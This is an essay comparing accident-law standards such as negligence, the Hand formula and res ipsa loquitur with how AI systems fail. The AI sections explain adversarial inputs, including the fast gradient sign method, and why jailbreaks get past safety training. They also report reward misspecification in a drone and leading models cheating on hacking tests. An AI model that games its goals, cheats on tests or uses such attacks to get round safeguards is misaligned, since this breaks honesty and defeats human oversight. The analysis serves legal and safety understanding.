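# AI failures unlike human mistakes, and legal standards built around human error

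## How the law judges mistakes, and the human errors it expects

Accident law, the main part of tort law, settles who pays when one person's activity injures another or damages their property. In the United States and other countries whose law descends from England's, judges built most of it case by case, and the cases were about people: a farmer who stacked his hay badly, a driver who looked away, a surgeon who left a sponge in a patient. The resulting standards rest on assumptions about how people make mistakes. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive cars, advise doctors and write software, and some of their mistakes are unlike anything a tired or careless person would do. Some legal scholars think such mistakes are too strange for any law based on fault, while others expect the existing rules to handle them. Some would simply compare a machine's accident rate with the human one,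 and others want liability without fault, or safety rules that apply before any harm occurs.

### Negligence and its elements

Most accident claims allege negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant must prove a duty of care, a breach of that duty, a causal link and actual harm. Cooter and Porat (2014), in *Lapses of Attention in Medical Malpractice and Road Accidents*, give an example that contains all four. A motorist drives from San Francisco to Los Angeles on a long, straight road in a car without cruise control. The speed limit is 70 miles per hour, which is also the reasonable speed, and he aims for 65. No driver can hold a car at exactly 65 for hours, so his speed varies with his attention. Near the end of the trip, he has an accident at 73 that he would have avoided at 70 or less. Suppose he hit a slower car from behind and injured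 its driver.

Duty is easy to establish here, because American tort law starts from the position that everybody owes everybody else reasonable care, as Rane (2024) explains in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*. The Los Angeles motorist breached that duty by driving at 73 miles per hour. The breach itself must also have caused the harm, and his presence on the road is not enough. His speed did make a difference, unlike the speed of a driver in an example from the legal economist Mark Grady (1994), in *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*. That driver passes a school at 26 miles per hour and hits a child who darted out so close that even driving at 10 miles per hour would not have saved them. Because the driver's speed made no difference, it cannot be grounds for liability.

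Courts also require foreseeability, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's place would have anticipated harm of that sort. The American law professor Harper (1932), in *The Foreseeability Factor in the Law of Torts*, thought this was probably the most powerful and uniform policy in tort law. In his account, a reasonable person must have been able to foresee the general type of injury and the general class of people in danger, but not the precise chain of events. So the motorist could not escape liability by showing that this particular collision happened in a freakish way, since anyone would expect speeding to cause collisions.

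The limit excludes some real losses. Harper cites an 1896 Texas case in which a railway company had failed to lock a cattle pen properly. A passing train frightened the cattle, which crashed through a gate, damaged a man's property and injured him. He recovered for the property but not for his injuries, because the court thought a loose pen was likely to lead to property damage but not to personal injury. Harper conceded that the concept is elastic and that its boundaries shift with experience. Older courts refused compensation for damage caused only by the air shock from blasting, because they thought the danger of blasting was flying debris. Later courts counted the shock among the ordinary dangers. Courts therefore choose, case by case, how generally to describe a harm. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, adds that foreseeability is also part of deciding duty and breach,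 and that it limits liability partly because human foresight is limited.

To decide breach, the jury compares the defendant's conduct with that of the reasonable person, an imagined careful person. *The American Negligence Rule* (Grady, 2019) traces the idea to two English cases. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a hayrick that was liable to catch fire by itself. His neighbour warned him several times, and he answered that he would chance it. When the neighbour's cottages burned down, the man pleaded that he had acted in good faith on his best judgement. The court refused to let the standard vary with each defendant's intelligence. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks Co.* (1856), a company's new hydrants failed in an exceptional frost and flooded a house. Baron Alderson, one of the judges, described negligence as a failure to act as a reasonable man would, guided by the "considerations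 which ordinarily regulate the conduct of human affairs". The company won because nobody yet had experience of how such a system behaved in such cold, so a reasonable man would not have foreseen the danger.

Courts in New York and California still give jurors much the same test, asking in a few general sentences what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation. This reasonable person is not simply the average person. In Rane's example, the average person may occasionally text while driving, but the reasonable person would not. Theorists disagree about how to define reasonableness, however, and some do base it on average conduct. In *The Reasonableness Machine*, Sheppard (2021) classifies their interpretations, which also include weighing costs and benefits, following community conventions and applying plain morality.

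### The Hand formula

The calculation of costs and benefits goes back to a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, broke loose from a Manhattan pier and sank while her bargee, the attendant who was supposed to look after her, was ashore. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for having nobody aboard. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge, reasoned that the answer depended on how likely the barge was to break away, how much damage would follow and how burdensome it was to keep a man there. Lawyers write the test as an inequality. A person is negligent for leaving out a precaution when

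B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the probability of that loss which the precaution would have removed.

Suppose that a speed alarm for the motorist's car costs $50, and that without it there is a 1 in 10,000 chance, over the life of the car, of a crash that does $1,000,000 of damage. The expected loss is $1,000,000 ÷ 10,000, or $100. The alarm costs less than that, so leaving it out is negligent. Leaving it out would not be negligent if the alarm cost $150. It also would not be negligent if the $50 alarm prevented only four in ten such crashes, because the alarm would then reduce the expected loss by only $40. The formula requires only those precautions that are worth their cost, and it works only if someone could have roughly estimated P beforehand.

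In practice, few juries do this arithmetic. According to Grady, most receive the general instruction about a careful person, and judges use cost-benefit reasoning mainly to overturn verdicts that would require too much precaution.

### When nobody can say what went wrong

Sometimes a claimant cannot identify a specific careless act. In one case, a barrel rolled out of an upstairs warehouse window and badly hurt a man below, who had no way of knowing what had happened inside. His lawyer argued that barrels do not normally roll out of windows. LSU Law's *Res Ipsa Loquitur* traces the doctrine of the same name, roughly "the thing speaks for itself", to this case. Where the doctrine applies, the judge tells jurors that they may infer negligence from the fact that the accident happened. Some American states let jurors decide whether to draw the inference, while others require it unless the defendant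 rebuts it. In both, a defendant who can show that he took proper care still wins.

Twerski (2009), in *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, compares res ipsa loquitur with negligence per se, a seemingly quite different doctrine under which breaking a safety statute counts as negligence. He argues that in both, the claimant proves fault from a generalisation, and the defendant can prevail only by showing that the generalisation does not fit the facts. Barrels that fall from windows usually do so because somebody was careless, and people who break safety statutes are usually careless too, but both inferences are only as reliable as the experience behind them.

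### Products, strict liability and rules that apply in advance

If the motorist's accelerator had stuck, his victim might have sued the manufacturer. A product liability claim requires a defect, and Selbst summarises the three kinds that American courts recognise. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the blueprint, as when one soda bottle in a batch explodes. The maker is liable even if the factory was careful. A design defect lies in the blueprint itself, and courts apply one of two tests. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative existed and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. Under the consumer expectations test, it is defective if the product is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer would expect. Lastly, a maker may be liable for failing to warn of a danger in the product.

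The risk-utility test closely resembles the Hand formula. Grady gives the example of an aircraft cargo door. A latch like the one on the Fort Knox vault would have held, but an airline does not have to fit one. The consumer expectations test depends instead on how ordinary people think a thing normally behaves.

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of fault. Besides defective goods, courts have applied it to unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting and keeping vicious animals. Harper explains this on social and economic grounds. The activity may be too useful to call negligent, but a person who creates unusual risks for his own advantage should pay for the resulting harm. He is liable only for the kind of harm that made the activity dangerous. The owner of a vicious dog is liable for its bites even if he chained it securely, but a visitor who trips over the dog while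 it sleeps would have to prove negligence.

Strict liability is an outcome-based rule: harm triggers it, and it does not prescribe how to avoid that harm. A process rule prescribes steps to take before any harm, such as testing, inspection or record-keeping, and a person can break it without hurting anybody. Negligence combines the two. Harper is firm that there is no liability without harm, so every driver who reached 73 on the Los Angeles road that afternoon and got home without harming anyone owes nothing. Once there is harm, the court judges conduct. A driver who kept to 65, watched the road and still hit a car that swerved into his lane would not be liable for negligence, but he would have to pay under strict liability.

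Process rules also enter negligence law through negligence per se. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an authoritative summary of American law quoted in CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur*, treats an unexcused breach of a statute as negligence if the statute was meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Harper describes a 1913 Kansas case in which a train standing illegally across a public crossing blocked a man's view of the engine that struck him. He could not recover damages based on the statute alone, because it was meant to prevent traffic delays, not to keep views clear.

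### The errors that these standards expect

A jury needs some idea of how people normally fail to decide what a careful driver would have noticed, and a judge needs it to decide which accidents are themselves evidence of negligence. The human error profile is the typical pattern of people's mistakes: what kinds they make, when, how often and with what warning signs. Legal rules seldom spell it out, so judges and jurors rely on their own experience.

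Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, came close to stating it in *The Common Law* (1881), the book to which Grady traces the orthodox theory of negligence. Holmes argued that courts cannot measure each defendant's powers and limits, so they hold everyone to what would be blameworthy in the average man, a person of ordinary intelligence and prudence. They make no allowance for someone born hasty and awkward, because his slips trouble his neighbours as much as culpable neglect would. "Average" here describes abilities, so it does not conflict with Rane's texting driver. The law assumes that people have ordinary eyesight, memory and sense, and requires them to use these with care.

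Holmes made an exception for a distinct defect that everyone can recognise, such as blindness, when it makes a precaution impossible. Grady points out that other people can adjust their own precautions to a defect they can see, a reason Holmes did not stress. People also adjust to ordinary weaknesses. Drivers leave a gap in front of them, and parents hold a child's hand at the kerb, partly because they know the mistakes drivers tend to make.

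Harper's account of foreseeability rests on the same knowledge. He wrote that a reasonable person recognizes danger from general experience, not any individual's. This experience consists of knowledge, hunches and instincts that often defy analysis, the common sense that makes social life possible. For example, people knew without a study that attention drifts towards the end of a long, straight drive.

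Grady turned this background knowledge into a theory. Economists' models of tort law implied that if everyone understands the Hand formula and courts apply it without error, no one gains by being careless, so no one should be. Yet carelessness is common. Some economists suggested that careless drivers were those who found care unusually burdensome, such as a driver whose stiff neck makes it hard to check his blind spot. Grady found this unconvincing, since people with healthy necks also fail to look.

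His own answer starts by distinguishing two kinds of precaution. A durable precaution, such as a fire escape or an aircraft's radar, is bought once and then protects people for years. A nondurable precaution, such as looking for pedestrians, counting sponges or checking that a door is locked, has to be repeated. People miss repeated precautions at some low rate, however sensible they are, because perfect consistency takes more effort than the single acts added together. He remarks that even tennis champions do not try to eliminate their unforced errors. He calls an inadvertent miss of a precaution a compliance error, as distinct from a decision to do without a worthwhile precaution.

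According to an estimate published in 1962, a driver makes about 200 observations and 20 decisions per mile, and one error every two miles. A near collision happens once every 500 miles, a collision once every 61,000, an injury once every 430,000 and a death once every 16 million. These figures are rough and the roads have changed since, but the estimate implies about 30,000 errors for every collision. Nearly all human driving errors have no consequences, and the ones that reach a court are the same ordinary kind as the rest.

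Both sorts of negligence appear in a Kentucky case, *Mackey v. Allen* (1965). A building had two outer doors, one to a clinic and one to a dark basement. A woman took the wrong door and fell. Some weeks later, a pharmacist in the building let a delivery in through the basement door and forgot to lock it again, and another visitor fell down the steps. The clinic was liable because it had not put up a warning sign. A sign would have been a cheap, lasting precaution, so leaving it out fails the Hand formula. The pharmacist was liable because he forgot to lock the door, and nobody treated it as relevant that he had been busy filling prescriptions.

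Grady suggests that a pharmacist who forgets to lock the door only once in a career may be as careful as anyone can expect a sensible person to be. Courts hold people liable anyway, he argues, because they cannot tell an inevitable lapse from an avoidable one. An injured pedestrian, for example, could hardly rebut a driver's assurance that she had been looking carefully until that moment. Grady calls the result a pocket of strict liability inside negligence.

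The same theory explains some results under res ipsa loquitur that seem odd given how much more safety equipment airliners carry than boats. One court let a jury infer negligence when a commercial airliner vanished without trace between Alaska and Seattle in good weather, but another refused to draw the inference when a crab boat vanished in equally good weather. Safety equipment removes most of the accidents that would otherwise be unavoidable, but people must repeatedly inspect and watch every gauge, radar and backup system, which creates more chances for human error. Human error is therefore the likelier explanation when an airliner does go down, an inference that depends entirely on knowing how people fail at repetitive tasks.

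In 1994 Grady thought that courts usually demanded perfect compliance, but by 2019 he had collected many American cases in which juries forgave plain lapses and appeal courts let the verdicts stand. They included drivers who hit the car in front and offered no excuse, pharmacists who dispensed the wrong drug, and surgeons who left sponges behind. Cooter and Porat describe a similar case, in which a policeman looked away for a moment to hang up his radio microphone and ran into a car that had stopped at a junction. The jury found him not negligent, and the court of appeals agreed that jurors could treat the lapse as reasonable. Cooter and Porat say that drivers are usually not forgiven for such lapses, so they and Grady differ on how common forgiveness is, but both accounts concern errors that jurors could imagine making themselves.

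Other doctrines allow for other familiar human failings. A person facing a sudden emergency he did not create need not choose as well as he would with time to think. Courts have excused drivers who crashed because of a sneeze or an unforeseen faint. In a 1967 Missouri case, a passenger who woke from a doze, grabbed the wheel and caused a collision was not held liable because he was half asleep. A Minnesota court had held a fully awake passenger liable for much the same act. Judges can draw such fine distinctions because everyone knows roughly how sleep, panic and reflexes affect people.

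### Safety rules built on human weakness

Legislators and regulators draw on the same knowledge when they write process rules. Fatigue builds up over hours of driving, and tired drivers judge their own tiredness poorly, so American federal rules generally allow lorry drivers at most 11 hours of driving after 10 hours off duty. Alcohol slows drivers' reactions while raising their confidence, and most American states set the limit at a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 per cent. Both rules use something easy to measure, hours or breath alcohol, in place of a state of mind that an inspector cannot see. People differ in their tolerance for alcohol, but they are similar enough for a single limit to be useful.

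A driving test makes a larger assumption, that candidates who show the tested skills also have many others that it doesn't test. For perhaps half an hour, the examiner watches the candidate make some turns, handle a junction and park. Nobody checks whether the candidate can recognise a pedestrian in fancy dress, or a stop sign half covered in snow. Human candidates who pass can nearly always do both, because they have already spent some sixteen years or more seeing, walking and getting out of the way of things.

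### What shared human nature does for the law

Because people are alike, they can predict one another without knowing one another's thoughts. Neither a pedestrian on a crossing nor the judge two years later can see into a driver's mind. Holmes thought inner states so far beyond a court's reach that a man might have "as bad a heart as he chooses" so long as his conduct kept within the rules. *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a 2026 article by Rane, says people can still read each other because they share a biology, basic experiences such as eating and laughing, and often much of a culture. Psychologists call the resulting ability to infer what others intend and will do "theory of mind". Rane grants that people lie about their motives and often do not know them, and claims only that they are easier to read than an AI system. That is usually enough for accident law. A pedestrian who sees a driver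 staring at his lap can tell that he may not stop, even if she does not know why he is looking down.

Sanctions also depend on shared human nature. In his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*, Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know only the law to look at it as a bad man does, who cares only about the material consequences. A court can predict that even this man, who has no conscience to appeal to, will mind losing his money or his liberty. Most people are easier to influence, because they also fear injury to themselves and would be ashamed to face the family of someone they had hurt.

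The threat of damages cannot stop a lapse at the moment it occurs, because a person who lapses is by definition not thinking about it. Grady quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who says that if people cannot control an act, a heavy penalty will only drive them to give up the activity. Cooter and Porat note that the motorist who could not choose his exact speed could still choose to sleep well the night before, stop for a rest or a coffee, glance at the speedometer more often, or aim for 60. They call these choices second-order precautions, because they change the odds of a lapse. The threat of damages can influence these choices, and it helps that everybody knows what they are. Economic models and evidence are needed to determine how strongly liability affects them, since drivers carry insurance because they expect to slip sometimes.

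### Corporations

An obvious objection is that the law already deals with defendants that are not human. Courts have held corporations liable for accidents since the age of the railways, though a corporation has no body, childhood or capacity for shame, and its workings are opaque to outsiders. If shared human nature were so important, negligence law should have failed with corporations long ago.

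Corporations act through people, so the law could still judge their accidents as human mistakes. In *Kehoe v. Central Park Amusement Co.* (1931), another of Grady's cases, a roller coaster employee had to apply a brake before each car reached a certain curve. Once, he failed to apply it, and nobody could say why. The car left the track, and the appeal court called the failure clear negligence in itself. The company paid for an error that any passenger could understand, a single lapse in a dull, repetitive job. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so most corporate accidents reach the court as somebody's forgotten inspection or misread gauge. Jurors can also understand failures of policy, because they recognise haste or greed when managers skip maintenance to meet a budget.

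Sanctions also affect people. Damages reduce profits, so owners press managers, who worry about their pay and jobs. This works imperfectly. A large firm can divide a decision among so many employees that nobody feels responsible for it, and an insurer may absorb the cost before anyone feels it. But these are weaknesses in how incentives pass between people, and the errors stay within the human error profile. If the amusement company had let software control the brake, its owners and managers would still have had money and reputations to lose, but the errors at the curve might no longer have followed any pattern that a passenger, manager or juror knew from experience.

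## How AI systems fail

A programmer could write the software for a roller coaster's brake by hand, as a list of instructions that apply the brake whenever a car passes a sensor. If the ride then crashed, an engineer could read the instructions and would probably find a familiar mistake, such as a wrong number or a forgotten case. Most AI systems today are instead built with machine learning, in which an algorithm works out a rule from examples that developers collect. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) points out that developers who build systems this way give up some control over the result, which can be hard to predict and sometimes impossible to understand.

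The rule usually takes the form of a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains that a network passes data through layers of simple connected units, and that each connection has a strength called a weight. During training, the algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's mistakes. In a network that recognises images, the early layers might learn to detect edges and the later ones faces. Nothing in this procedure makes the network rely on the features a person would use, and the network lacks a person's childhood experience of seeing and avoiding objects. Its mistakes can therefore have causes other than tiredness, haste or greed.

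### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) gives an example with a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and responds in words. Small changes to a picture of a military tank led the model to identify it as an ambulance.

The best-known explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and it is easiest to follow in a very simple classifier. Suppose that the classifier receives 1,000 brightness values, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. It multiplies each value by a weight of either +1 or −1, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. A certain photograph of a stop sign scores 4. An attacker who knows the weights darkens every point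 that has a weight of +1 by 0.01, and brightens every point that has a weight of −1 by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by 0.01, so together they lower it by

1,000 × 0.01 = 10

The score falls from 4 to −6, and the classifier no longer reports a stop sign.

A person would notice at most a faint grain. Ordinary digital images store brightness in 256 steps, so 0.01 is only two or three steps, and some points get lighter and others darker in a pattern unrelated to any shape in the picture. But the classifier adds up all the changes, which the attacker has chosen to push the total in the same direction. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.3, so an engineer who tested the classifier on grainy photographs would probably never discover the problem.

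The effect grows with the number of inputs. If there are n inputs with weights of average size m, and the attacker moves each input by ε, the score changes by ε × m × n. With 100,000 brightness values instead of 1,000, the same invisible adjustment would shift the score by 1,000.

A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum. Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that many networks nevertheless behave much like one, because designers choose nearly linear components to make training easier. An attacker can then calculate the best direction in which to push each input value. Their formula for the change, which they called the fast gradient sign method, is

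η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the original input, y is the correct answer and θ stands for the network's weights. J measures the error that training tries to reduce. The gradient, ∇ₓJ, shows how fast the error would rise or fall as each input value increased. The sign function keeps only the direction, +1 or −1, and ε sets the size of the step. The attacker adds the result, η, to the image to increase the error. Training uses a very similar calculation, but adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

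With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, this method changed how GoogLeNet, a leading image network of the time, classified a photograph. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a larger ε of 0.25 on handwritten digits, which people could still read easily. One network misread 89.4 per cent of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent in its wrong answers. Its confidence scores gave no warning of these errors, whereas a driver who can't make out a sign usually knows it and slows down.

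The theory behind the formula is that networks are linear in the region between an ordinary image and its altered version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this directly and found that they were not, and that they were less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. Engineers can use the formula to produce these failures on demand without agreeing on why they happen.

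Defences have helped but not solved the problem. When Goodfellow and colleagues included altered digits in the training data, the error rate on such digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, but the network was still highly confident when it was wrong. Twelve years later, the tank attack required calculations through only the part of the model that processes images, which reduced the computation needed, and it worked on several open-source models. Commercial models are vulnerable too. *SGHA-Attack* (2026), which presents another attack of this kind, cites a 2025 paper whose title reports a success rate of over 90 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, although the attackers could not see the models' weights.

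### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that leads a model to break the rules its developer trained into it. Most of the research concerns language models, which developers train in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge and ability. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with making weapons. *Jailbroken* (2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in this process.

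AI systems can fail because their developers' objectives compete. Training rewards the model for doing what users ask, but also for refusing harmful requests. Some inputs call for both, and the outcome depends on which tendency training happened to make stronger for that kind of input. A jailbreak is an input for which the tendency to help is stronger. Developers can't simply strengthen refusal until jailbreaks stop working, because the model would also start to refuse harmless requests, which training rightly penalises.

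The other weakness is that a model can understand and answer requests that its safety training never covered. This happens because pretraining draws on nearly every kind of text, while the examples that teach refusal are far fewer and less varied. Con artists also talk people into breaking rules, but a person who knows why a rule exists can often apply it to an unfamiliar request. Safety training does not reliably give models this ability.

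This explanation is plausible but incomplete. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a prominent hypothesis and adds that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail under particular attacks.

Jailbreaks have become harder to find, though this varies greatly between developers. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 advanced models since late 2023. According to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the institute found universal jailbreaks, which work for many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested. In the heavily defended area of biological misuse, however, breaking one model took an expert about 40 times as much effort as breaking another released six months earlier.

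In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. It reported that the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood its attacks, while those on xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. FAR.AI also published a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that some developers already use. This standard would help a judge apply the Hand formula, because it identifies precautions that at least some companies consider affordable.

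### Hallucination

In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular language models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). ChatGPT gave a title from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002, DeepSeek a different one from Harvard in 2005, and Llama a third from MIT in 2007. All three sounded like real dissertations in his field, but every title and year was wrong. These errors are called hallucinations, false statements that a model produces fluently and presents as true.

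Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to produce text that resembles its training text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns. A model cannot work out a birthday that was missing from its training data, because birthdays follow no such pattern. But it has learned what statements about birthdays look like, so it can easily produce one anyway. Its guess will almost always be false, since only one of 365 possible dates is correct.

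How often this happens depends on how many facts the training data lacks, which nobody can count directly. Kalai and his co-authors estimate it with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them belong to species she has caught only once, the chance that her next butterfly belongs to a species she has not yet caught is about 20 in 100. Likewise, if a fifth of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once, about a fifth of similar questions will be about people whose birthday does not appear at all.

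They proved that, with at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures how poorly calibrated the model is, or roughly how far its probabilities depart from the true frequencies. Pretraining tends to keep it small.

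If s is 0.2, δ is zero, and there are 364 wrong dates for each person and a billion training examples, the second term is about 0.0055 and the third about 0.0050. The error rate is then at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19 per cent. This assumes that the training data contain no mistakes. Real data do, which pushes the rate up, so one should expect errors on about a fifth or more of such questions.

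The bound applies only to base models, which have had pretraining but not post-training. A finished product could avoid hallucination by saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that products often fail to do this because of how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". Even a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring. Developers tune their models to do well on such tests, which produces models that guess. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the other gave only partial credit.

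"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that tests penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and "I don't know" scores zero. Guessing then raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent sure. A model that is 30 per cent sure would score an average of 0.3 − (0.7 × 9), or −6 points, by guessing, so it would do better to admit that it doesn't know.

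Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that students bluff in exams too, but students learn outside school that it is often better to admit uncertainty. Developers mostly evaluate language models with exams. On this account, hallucination results partly from how people choose to award marks, even though it looks unlike human error. The argument is strongest as an explanation of why models guess. It does not give an error rate for any particular finished product, because that rate depends on the product's post-training and on whether it can look things up.

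Other false answers result from how language models receive text. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three when the researchers asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and models from other companies gave answers as high as seven. The correct answer is one, as a child who can spell would say. Language models receive text in chunks, in this case D, EEP, SEE and K, so they have no direct access to the individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a newer model that writes out intermediate steps, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

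Hallucinations "have become less common", according to a press release for the *International AI Safety Report* that AAP, an Australian news agency, carried in February 2026. The report itself still lists fabricated information among the failures of current systems and states that current techniques do not make failures rare enough for many high-stakes uses. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) cites an Associated Press report that the consulting firm Deloitte would partially refund the Australian government for a report with apparent AI-generated errors. Lawyers have also submitted briefs that cite nonexistent cases.

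### Unfamiliar conditions and badly specified goals

Machine learning finds patterns in a particular collection of examples. An input unlike those examples is called out-of-distribution, and good results in training are little guide to how the model will handle it. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, trained a network on about 7,400 photographs of cats and dogs to recognise 37 breeds. When they tested it on 18,500 new photographs from the web, it mistook a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat in nearly 10 per cent of cases. They attribute most fatal crashes of self-driving cars to errors that people rarely make, such as a Tesla's failure to recognise a white lorry against a cloudy sky.

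Sometimes a model creates the unfamiliar conditions itself. Lemley and Casey describe a project from the 1990s in which researchers trained models on data from 78 hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One system learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment raised their chances of survival above average. The pattern in the data was real, but it depended on the intensive care. If hospitals had used the prediction to decide who could go home, asthma patients would have lost the treatment that was keeping them alive. The researchers noticed the problem in time because this model was simple enough for them to read its rules.

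Training can also go wrong because the goal does not capture what the developers want. In Lemley and Casey's best-known example, engineers were training a drone to stay inside a circle and fly towards its centre. The drone received positive feedback for successful flights and improved for a while, but then it began to turn away from the centre and fly out of the circle whenever it came near the edge.

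The engineers eventually realised that their own test procedure had taught the drone to leave the circle. Whenever it left during a test, somebody switched it off, carried it back inside and restarted it. Suppose that flying from the edge to the centre took ten seconds, but leaving the circle took only one. If the drone's software recorded nothing while it was off, leaving the circle seemed to move it almost instantly to a place nearer the centre. The training algorithm favoured whatever brought the drone to the centre fastest, so near the edge it favoured leaving the circle.

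Lemley and Casey heard this story in a talk at a Stanford conference in June 2014 and knew of no earlier account in print. It is an anecdote, without data or a named company, but the mechanism is simple and requires no malfunction. The engineers had rewarded the drone for reaching the centre and overlooked that it was also learning from their habit of carrying it back. A student pilot would have known that they wanted the drone to fly there. Selbst finds the story amusing because no human would think of doing this. He adds that a person flying the drone with a joystick on the software's advice would have recognised the advice to leave the circle as nonsense and ignored it.

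More capable models still have these problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged" because they excel at some very difficult tasks and fail at some basic ones, and notes that they struggle with unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects many cases in which a language model performs a task well until someone makes a minor change to it, such as rewording the question. Models also still exploit badly specified goals. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that all five leading models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested for cheating on hacking tasks did cheat.

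A short test of a few skills, such as a driving test, reveals less about a model than about a person. Testers may even have to check whether a model can tell a cat from a dog. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which a model's results before release do not reliably predict its usefulness or risks afterwards.

### The same flaw in every copy

When the Kentucky pharmacist forgot to lock the basement door, the mistake did not affect other pharmacists' doors. A trained model, however, is a file of numbers that is identical in every copy of that version. If an altered image, a jailbreak, a gap in the training data or an unusual situation makes one copy fail, the others will probably fail too.

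Suppose 10,000 drivers pass an unusual road sign, and each independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading it. About 10 will misread it. Now suppose 10,000 cars running the same model pass the sign, and before anyone has tested it, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model misreads signs of this kind. The expected number of errors is still 10, but in the simplest case either all 10,000 cars will misread the sign or none will.

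In practice, copies with the same flaw do not behave identically. Cars approach a sign from different angles and in different light, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew, it guessed each time and gave three different wrong dates.

Models from different developers can share some flaws. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that an altered image that fools one network often fools others with different designs and training data. In their own tests, images designed to fool one network caused errors 40.9 per cent of the time in another. An attacker can therefore develop an image on a model he controls and use it against one whose weights are secret. Jailbreaks spread more simply, because anyone who finds one can publish it for others to use on the same model.

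Repairs can spread in the same way. A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it for every user at once, whereas nobody can correct a habit in every human driver overnight. This does not work for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. As the *International AI Safety Report* points out, developers cannot recall these models after release, so a flaw discovered later will remain in every copy that its owner does not replace.

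## The view that machine errors are too strange for fault-based law

A negligence claim requires that someone could have anticipated the harm and taken care to avoid it. Some legal scholars doubt that people can do this for many AI errors. If they are right, someone injured by an AI system may know which system caused the injury and still be unable to win a lawsuit against anyone.

The worry is older than today's AI. Curtis Karnow, a technology lawyer in San Francisco, began *Liability for Distributed AI* (1996) with a remark that a program might "arrive at very strange answers". He discussed a registry for such programs and compared it with traditional insurance. In *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013), he suggested that neither negligence nor strict liability would be enough to hold companies liable for selling or using autonomous robots.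 He excluded the drones of the time, which he did not consider autonomous.

Foreseeability matters even under strict liability, which usually covers only the kind of harm that made an activity dangerous. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) summarises Karnow's argument that neither the actions of complicated robots nor the resulting harm is foreseeable in the legal sense, because the robots interact with unpredictable surroundings.

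### Errors that the user cannot catch

Karnow was writing about machines that act by themselves, while Selbst focuses more on AI that advises people, such as a program that suggests diagnoses to a doctor. A doctor who relies on such a program still owes her patient reasonable care, so an injured patient would normally sue her for negligence.

Selbst starts with bounded rationality, the economic idea that people lack much of the information they would need to make perfect choices and could not process all of it if they had it. He argues that negligence law allows for these limits through foreseeability. When a court calls a harm unforeseeable, it is deciding that a reasonable person could not have known of the danger or did not need to think about it.

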